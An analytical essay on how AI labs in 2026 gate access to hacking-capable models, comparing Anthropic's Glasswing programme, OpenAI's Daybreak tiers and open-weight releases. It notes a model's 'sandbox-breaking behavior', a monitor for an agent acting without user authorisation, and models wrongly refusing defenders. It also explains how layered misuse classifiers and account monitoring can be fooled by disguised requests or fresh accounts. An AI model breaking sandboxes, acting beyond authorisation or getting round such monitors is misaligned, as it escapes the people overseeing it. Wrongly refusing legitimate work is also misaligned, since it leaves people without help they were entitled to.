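To decide how to release a model, a developer first measures how well it hacks, on a scale from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's skills are often uneven, and its highest score counts, so one that rates 2 at hiding its tracks and 5 at finding flaws is rated 5 overall. The developer then decides what it most wants to protect, such as widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who could help.

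The developer judges defenders by their maturity, meaning how well they can use the model and keep it out of the wrong hands, and by their criticality, meaning how much harm an attack on them would cause. A company that makes an operating system is high on both. A water utility is critical but may have almost no security staff, so the developer might help it more by giving the model to the firm that supplies its security tools. The more dangerous the model, the more maturity the developer should demand. As people fix flaws and rivals catch up, it can give more defenders access.

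The developer uses the model's hacking skill to estimate the risk of releasing it. This is a weak point because the risk also depends on how cheap the model is to run, how quickly attackers adopt it and how fast their targets can patch, all of which are much harder to measure.

Two months before Glasswing, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) proposed tying release more closely to skill in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Developers would number each version of a hacking model, run standard tests of its offensive skill, and assign it to a release tier that determines where and how it may operate. They would confine offensive models to cyber ranges, which are sealed-off replicas of real networks, and log everything the models do there. Developers would then use the flaws these models find to train separate models that can only detect and repair flaws, and could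 release those safely.

Under this system a lab could not release a more dangerous version just because it had already approved the previous one. But the tier's accuracy depends on the tests. Zhuo and colleagues list several tests of generating attacks, and the best AI agents at the time scored 54.5% on one and 0.2% on another. A lab that wanted a lower tier could get one by choosing a harder test. None of the tests they surveyed covered combining several exploits into one attack, which is how Mythos Preview took over Linux machines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes its own measured cyber threshold, but a high score would trigger closer scrutiny rather than decide the release. That decision would also take account of safeguards and the company's risk assessment.

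### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Project Glasswing began close to the "deny by default" end. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave model access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project.

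Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large portion of the world's "shared cyberattack surface". Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme. The criteria became more specific on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

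Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash. It gave $2.5 million of the cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. At that price, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens of output, enough to scan a lot of code. But about 96% of the commitment was free use of Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than its list price. The credits also don't pay volunteer maintainers for the time they need to check the reports they receive.

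The April announcement included no terms for monitoring the partners. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. It wants the records so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on them, and it logs each time a person views them. The drawback for partners is that a bank that asks Mythos about a security flaw in its own systems leaves a description of that flaw on someone else's servers for a month.

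The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that members at first had to keep their findings inside the programme and report them to Anthropic. This restriction didn't suit the programme's purpose, because the same code is often used in thousands of companies' products, and most of those companies were not members. While Glasswing still had only 40 to 50 members, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms on giving maintainers time to patch.

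The new terms spread the findings more widely but left the model with the same few organisations, and Anthropic, which chose them, has a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were using the model through Glasswing, and competitors left out of the programme had to compete with them without it.

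Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose organisations based on how many people depend on their code. This defence has considerable merit, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never heard of Mythos. The defence is much weaker for a hospital whose custom-built records system no Glasswing member will ever scan.

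The company also presents the arrangement as temporary. In April it suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might ideally take on this work in the medium term. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. It has since widened access considerably, but in October it was still taking the applications itself.

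### The split between Fable and Mythos

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards yet. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

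Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Fable to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 does not have the hacking classifiers, and at first only Glasswing members could use it.

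One week seems a short time to develop safeguards that nobody had. Anthropic managed it partly by demanding less precision. On 2 June it had described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough". It tuned Fable's to be strong and accepted that they would also catch harmless requests, with some fallback to Opus in just under 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged the over-blocking in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) and said the company had wanted to make the model generally accessible, safely, "as soon as we could". The trade is reasonable for most customers but bad for security researchers outside Glasswing, because most of their work involves requests that Fable passes to Opus.

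The US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June. Poireault (2026) reported their return on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

The split also helps answer the objection that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or because a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Computing power was tight. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as its successors, and in June Anthropic limited how long subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost, saying it would restore the model to their plans when capacity allowed. But a shortage cannot explain why the company then opened Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for a few. They are the same model at the same price, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so serving each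 should take about the same computing power. A shortage may still have made the April decision easier.

The charge that Anthropic held the model back for publicity is harder to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* notes that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, and relays Business Insider's point that the people best placed to warn about advanced AI also stand to make fortunes from it. Anthropic said it restricted the model because its safeguards weren't ready. Outsiders can at least confirm that the model was dangerous without them, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg all patched flaws it had found. The patches don't reveal the company's motives, and it may well have welcomed the attention.

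### From a closed list to applications

On 21 August, Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos 5 by letting customers on its Enterprise plan use the model's results without prompting it directly. They could have it scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which reports each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from users who can type whatever they like, because they can steer the model towards writing an attack. Users who only receive suggested patches have much less ability to do this.

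Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the tools they already sell, and set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, for securing open-source software. The partnerships are probably its best answer to the complaint about kingmaking, since a hospital could now benefit through its existing supplier without an invitation from Anthropic, but they also make the existing suppliers more important. A report that pinpoints a serious flaw is useful to an attacker even if it includes no exploit. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account.

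Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, reported an upgrade of the public model on 2 September. The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging that programme with Glasswing. The Cyber Verification Program had until then given vetted security professionals looser limits on Anthropic's less capable models. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

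*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the programme's three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and is open only to organisations. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier, Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, and those with Defense Access have until 15 December to adopt logins that resist phishing. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

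In six months, Anthropic had gone from something near "deny by default" to managed access. On 8 October, while launching a wider programme to protect infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) still wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Widening access before then fits the original argument for the restriction. If rivals are about to have equal models, the defenders' head start ends when they do, whether or not the patching is complete, and every defender still without access at that point is worse off for having waited.

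The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, keep the same division. Fable is available to all users, while organisations apply for Mythos through the verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Unverified enterprise customers can still run Mythos 5.2 on their code through Claude Security. Both models cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Glasswing members in April.

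## The case for broad release with safeguards and verified access

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, OpenAI said it would open its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI sells its general models to everyone, with safeguards that block the most dangerous uses, and loosens those safeguards for defenders who can show who they are and what work they do.

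### Judging the user as well as the model

A request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from a maintainer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why restrictions meant to stop attackers have often hindered defenders. A filter that checks only the wording of the request has to allow both people or block both. If OpenAI also knows who is asking, it can treat them differently. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore argues that risk depends on the user and the use as well as on the model.

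OpenAI also wants defenders of every size to have the tools. It does not think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it would rather publish objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, and automate the decisions over time. A small town's water utility could apply to OpenAI, though it would be very unlikely to have been on Anthropic's first list.

On this view, delaying release achieves little. OpenAI points out that existing models already help people find flaws, and that attackers can get more out of them by using more computing power. In February it expected many models with similar abilities to be widely available soon, some with open weights.

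Anthropic made much the same forecast as OpenAI but drew the opposite conclusion. Its approach of giving access to a short list suits flaws in widely used programs. OpenAI has the stronger case on badly configured servers and custom-built systems, because only their owners can fix them and there are too many owners to put on a list.

Finally, OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system carefully, watching how people use it, and improving the model and its safeguards in response. There is some evidence that this works. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI had built for them, kept refusing legitimate work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 57.3% of the company's own set of advanced security requests, while its successor completed 95.0%.

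This kind of learning reveals wrongful refusals more readily than successful attacks, though, because defenders complain when a model wrongly refuses them, while attackers who get past the safeguards keep quiet. OpenAI can learn from the attackers it catches, but by then they may already have a working exploit. In April, the company also expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models, but by August it was holding back Astra to build stronger safeguards.

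### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, and that it called the rating a precaution. According to OpenAI's system card, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, up from 8 for the previous version. It solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security lab.

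At this point, anyone who logged in could use the model's hacking abilities by default. Only people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that the check required a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. Security teams that wanted an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

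The April expansion added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could join the programme by verifying themselves on a web page, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative. But OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber itself only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

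In May, OpenAI offered defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The preview was hardly better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse fewer requests. In June, OpenAI released the full version to trusted defenders. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a security benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general model then on sale, without the automatic filters that screen other customers' security requests. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to find zero-days and combine exploits. OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater privileges, so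 OpenAI's choice of whom to approve matters a great deal.

OpenAI was much more restrictive with Astra, its first Critical model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that a small group of "alpha testers" got its full cybersecurity abilities in September. The group included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, all of them responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

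By late November, OpenAI listed these levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | What OpenAI checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | No security vetting | General models with full safeguards, for work such as reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a login secured with a physical key; for organisations, their security work and intended use | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older general models, for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins |
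| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses; individuals cannot apply | A separate review with stronger verification | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for penetration testing and writing exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | Their security set-up, including which network addresses they will connect from | The newest specialised model, which OpenAI rates Critical |

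In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either tier, but now they cannot apply for Red, and only a few have it as an exception. Blue users get looser limits on the original Astra only if they work in an organisation that has Red approval, and looser limits on GPT-6.2 Astra require Red itself. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore still faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's best model. OpenAI may have good reason to be more careful with Critical models, but these rules fall short of making the tools "as widely available as possible".

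### One request at different tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers worked in May. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit, with instructions, for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been public since December 2025 and let outsiders run their own code on a server.

When an ordinary customer asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit, either a filter stops the conversation with a warning, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. A verified defender using the same model gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and notes on fixing the flaw. The exploit is useful because a defender can run it after installing a patch to check that it no longer works.

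The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. The command only reports which operating system the machine runs, but running it requires breaking in. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for the verified defender and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the site, tries it on the practice server and breaks in.

In the published exchange, GPT-5.5-Cyber does not require proof that the user owns the website. The safeguards are OpenAI's earlier vetting of the organisation, the user's promise to attack only authorised systems, and monitoring that might catch a broken promise. Companies treat human penetration testers in roughly the same way, hiring them based on references and a contract. But a contractor who breaks the rules can attack fewer systems in a day than someone using the model.

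### The layers an ordinary user meets

OpenAI trains its models to recognise different kinds of security request. For low-risk requests, such as ordinary teaching or code that could conceivably help an attacker, the model is supposed to help fully. For complex exploits or large-scale scanning, it should give the most useful answer it can without the dangerous part. OpenAI calls this a safe completion. The model should refuse to help with harmful actions on other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware.

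A separate monitoring system checks the conversation in case the model gets this wrong. As OpenAI described it in February, a broad detector flags anything that might be dangerous, and a second classifier then analyzes the user's requests and the model's answers and tool use. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The system can block an answer or send the request to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* named GPT-5.2 as the fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex.

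Some attacks become visible only over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither question is necessarily alarming by itself, so OpenAI also keeps a running assessment of each account. An account with enough flags goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person.

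OpenAI's next step depends on how worried it is. In Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) says it may monitor the account more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the most advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. Investigators also look for misuse after the fact, partly using intelligence about known hacking groups.

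(Astra has another monitor for the model's own behaviour. If it thinks Astra is about to do something the user has not authorised, it can pause the task for the user to review, or stop it altogether when the request came from another company's software.)

Layering safeguards is useful because each one checks something different. Someone who tricks the model into answering still has to get the answer past the classifiers, and someone who does both a hundred times may leave a pattern in the account's history. But the layers are not fully independent. A request disguised well enough to fool the model probably looks more innocent to the classifier too, and an attacker who keeps opening new accounts leaves less history in each one.

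GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of a set of advanced requests for Daybreak Blue users, compared with 1.5% under its normal safeguards. The rate barely rose because Blue removed the filters but left the model's trained refusals in place. This explains why OpenAI trained separate cyber models instead of just switching off more filters. The requests were all for work OpenAI reserves for Red, such as bypassing logins, so the results don't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

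These checks also flag innocent users. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) cites dozens of false alarms that programmers had reported by April, and explains that repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to the weaker model, not just the suspicious ones. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that if a company does not give each of its users a separate identifier, the whole company can temporarily lose access to the model because of one user's suspicious behaviour. OpenAI says the checks affect only a small portion of traffic, but security professionals presumably account for much of that portion.

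### How different is this from Glasswing?

In April the two programmes looked like opposites. By September they had much more in common:

| | Anthropic, April | OpenAI, April | Anthropic, early September | OpenAI, early September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the fullest hacking ability | More than 50 organisations, with Mythos Preview | A limited group within a programme planned for thousands, with GPT-5.4-Cyber | About 200 organisations, with Mythos 5 | A small, mostly unnamed group, with Astra |
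| Basis of selection | How many people depend on the organisation's code | Identity checks and vetting as a defender | Importance of the organisation's systems, plus security requirements | Responsibility for critical infrastructure |
| What the public gets | No access to the model | GPT-5.4 with safeguards | Fable 5.1, which hands blocked requests to an older model | Astra, with exploit writing blocked |

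Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches in April partly because their models differed. Anthropic was restricting a model that had found flaws in every major operating system, whereas OpenAI was mostly loosening the limits on one it already sold to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* noted that OpenAI avoided comparing GPT-5.4-Cyber directly with Mythos. Wide access is easier to favour when the model is less dangerous. Once OpenAI judged that Astra could exploit many hardened systems unaided, it also restricted access to a small group of important organisations, and it disclosed less than Anthropic about who they were.

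Anthropic had meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's approach. It released Fable to everyone in June, though Dianne Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". By 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra, both companies were selling the public a highly capable general model and reserving its most dangerous cyber functions for customers they had approved. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version of Astra would review code for security flaws but not create exploits.

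OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on intermediate access for individuals. Since February, OpenAI had offered them a tier between public access and access for a small selected group, while Anthropic had offered one only for its less capable models. In October, Anthropic opened its lowest Mythos tier to individual researchers, so it may now be more open than OpenAI in giving individuals access to its strongest models, although that tier still blocks work that the higher tiers allow.

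### Who fails an identity check

Identity checks will exclude some honest people. OpenAI says that Daybreak "isn't available in every region", and Astra's system card mentions further steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions". A skilled researcher in one of those places cannot become eligible by proving good intentions. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms, and they would have to disclose their legal names to qualify. If someone fails verification, support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without promising to restore their access.

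OpenAI argues in its defence that these people keep the standard model, which can still review and patch code, and that some check is better than a hand-picked list. I.D. checks are a fairer basis than personal connections, but OpenAI's criteria are less objective than its April principles suggested. According to its help pages, approval also depends on an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which someone at OpenAI has to judge. Anthropic used similar reasoning to choose Glasswing's members.

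Even with a fairer application process, verified access helps only defenders who applied before they were attacked. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

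OpenAI tries to reach other defenders through companies that already protect them. OpenAI says approved security firms can build its cyber models into their products and services, so a small business could benefit without applying to OpenAI. This arrangement and Anthropic's similar partnerships make smaller defenders depend on suppliers that a lab has approved.

### Watching for misuse without reading everything

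Account-level review needs a record of what users did, but many businesses pay for a guarantee that no such record is kept. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals may need this to meet their legal duties. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit such arrangements for its more permissive cyber models, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI could see less. But by August it was offering both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud, according to its announcement *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

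Anthropic expected the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow and instead announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

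The records stay on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find signs of misuse, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity but not the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, and the customer can investigate and share the text to appeal.

This would remove much of the conflict for an honest bank with a careless or malicious employee, because the bank also wants to catch that employee. It is less convincing when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's reviewers would have to decide whether to ban the customer based on a category and a severity score, and only the suspects could show them the conversation. The August announcement also didn't explain how the system would handle customers who tampered with records on their own servers. Even so, OpenAI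 requires organisations that want its most dangerous product, GPT-6 Cyber, with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing first.

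## The case for open release and against gatekeeping

Even when an identity check is fair, one company still decides who passes. Some people who want models opened to everyone say it is unjust for a few firms to decide how well everyone else can defend themselves. Others say restricting access is futile because attackers will soon have the same ability whatever the labs do.

The complaints that gatekeeping is futile and that it is unjust depend on different facts, and each somewhat weakens the other. If anyone can download an equally capable model, the labs' restrictions are futile, but the labs also have little power over the people they turn away. If the restrictions do give the labs real power, they must be keeping something valuable out of reach, presumably from some attackers too. A fairer gatekeeper could cure the injustice, but no gatekeeper can make restrictions work when anyone can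 download an equal model.

### Power over other people's security

Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors" who don't answer to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that, besides deciding who gets the model, a private company now held "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of". Anthropic reports the flaws to maintainers, but until they ship a fix, Anthropic can do things to other people's computers that almost nobody else can.

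Restricting access could have effects that outlast any one model. According to Just Security, organisations without access may move their systems onto services run by the few large companies that have it, which would improve their security but make them dependent on those companies. European governments were asking why a private American firm was making decisions that affected their national security. The US government was also reportedly trying to limit who got access, by opposing Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations.

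Concentrating a dangerous ability in one place also makes that place a target for theft. Platformer noted that the incentive to steal Anthropic's model weights had just gone up. According to Just Security, at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

How far these objections support open weights depends on what is wrong with the present arrangement. Iwry objected that nobody had chosen Anthropic to make the decision, not that the decision was wrong. Giving the decision to a public body would answer that objection without releasing any weights. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest case for open models, and wants people to treat the technology as a public good. A public gatekeeper would not answer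 that argument, because government control of access would also concentrate power, possibly in a worse way.

### The people outside the gate

Exclusion that is unjust in principle is also unjust in practice only if the people left out could use the models that labs withhold. Some clearly could, such as a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library. The volunteer has the skill to read a bug report and fix the code, but may never hear of an access programme, or may live where the programme doesn't operate. Cost matters too. At its launch in August 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Mythos 5.2. A maintainer in a poor country who can pay for one long scan of the code with Mythos could pay for several with GLM-5.3.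 The maintainer can also download GLM-5.3, and nobody can cut off access to that copy.

The case for open release is weaker for the schools, hospitals and utilities that Just Security lists among those left out. Many of them run old systems that have no patches and that they can't afford to replace. Even if a hospital uses a model to find the flaws in such a system, it can't fix them, and an attacker with the same model could use them to break in. Open release may be worst for some of the people its supporters want to help, unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

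Independent security researchers have the clearest grievance. They have the skill to do the work, but when a model refuses a request, they lose time or have to go through an identity check that some of them will fail. An open model also lets them repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same weights, which companies don't guarantee for the models they host. The research group Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that could be chained into an attack. The group found one in the Firefox browser and built a website that could take files from a visitor's computer without a click. Asking a hosted model for such a site would set off most of the labs' safeguards.

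The evidence of harm to researchers is mostly anecdotal like this, and nobody seems to have counted the studies that refusals prevented. There is better evidence that restrictions annoy researchers enough to help competitors. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought Z.ai had rushed out an earlier model on a Saturday in June to profit from anger at Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers". Those safeguards concerned AI research more than hacking, but silent safeguards are a particular problem in any field. Unlike a refusal, a quietly worse answer doesn't alert researchers that something went wrong, so they may publish a false conclusion about what the model can do.

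### What openness has done for security before

Open-source developers have long held that software is safer when anyone can inspect it, or in Eric Raymond's phrase from the 1990s, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The OpenBSD flaw sat in public code for 27 years, so evidently too few people were inspecting it. Supporters of open models can reply that AI can now do the inspection, and that restricting the models wastes the main advantage of open code.

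A closer precedent for publishing a tool that attackers can use is SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it in 1995, and critics predicted a wave of break-ins. The wave didn't come, and such scanners became standard tools for network administrators. But administrators could already read about and fix the weaknesses SATAN looked for, and it did not find new ones or write attacks.

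Nolan recalls a case that went much worse, in which a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools in 2016 that are widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used some of the leaked code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history. Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The agency had kept a dangerous capability to itself and lost it anyway, as opponents of gatekeeping predict. But the damage came after publication, when Microsoft had already issued a patch that many owners hadn't installed. A model that can find flaws and write exploits helps administrators who have time to patch, as SATAN did, but exposes those who patch late to attacks like the ones that used the Shadow Brokers' tools.

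### If attackers will get it anyway

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a fuller case than most that restricting models is futile. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to their success than it could add to defence. They also avoid hosted models, where a lab's staff might catch them, and prefer open ones, which are only a few months behind and which they can retrain to be more useful for attacks. Restricting hosted models therefore mainly hinders defenders.

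This is true only if open models are good enough for the attacks that matter, attackers are willing to use them, and defenders gain little from the months in between. Anthropic accepts that the ability will spread, so the dispute is about those months. Saxe's point about skilled teams is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who gain most from a hacking model are those who couldn't break in before.

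Even if Saxe is right, his argument doesn't justify publishing the weights of a lab's strongest model. If open models trail by a few months, publishing the leading one today gives attackers its abilities months earlier. Saxe concludes, more carefully, that hosted models should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He argues separately that more American open weights would reduce dependence on Chinese models. He thinks that if American labs stop releasing open models, companies in democracies will run Chinese ones that execute commands on their servers, and that this danger "dramatically outweighs" the help that American weights would give attackers. That comparison depends on how likely it is that someone has hidden a back door in published Chinese weights, and he says little about this.

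The argument that a capability will spread regardless is also somewhat circular, because it spreads when labs publish it. Any single lab can truthfully say that others will publish if it doesn't, but that defense doesn't work for all the labs together. Saxe answered in July that stopping the spread would take a degree of cooperation between the United States and China that has failed on other issues. In October, China proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The draft may never apply to published weights, but it suggests that Beijing also sees a reason to slow the spread.

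Events since July have made at least one supporter of open models less certain. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about them, argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little had visibly changed in the month after its weights were released. A run of critical flaws that people named "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He still expects people to muddle through.

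### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer cannot check users' identities or ban their accounts, so it can act against misuse only before it publishes the weights. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more training. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during that training.

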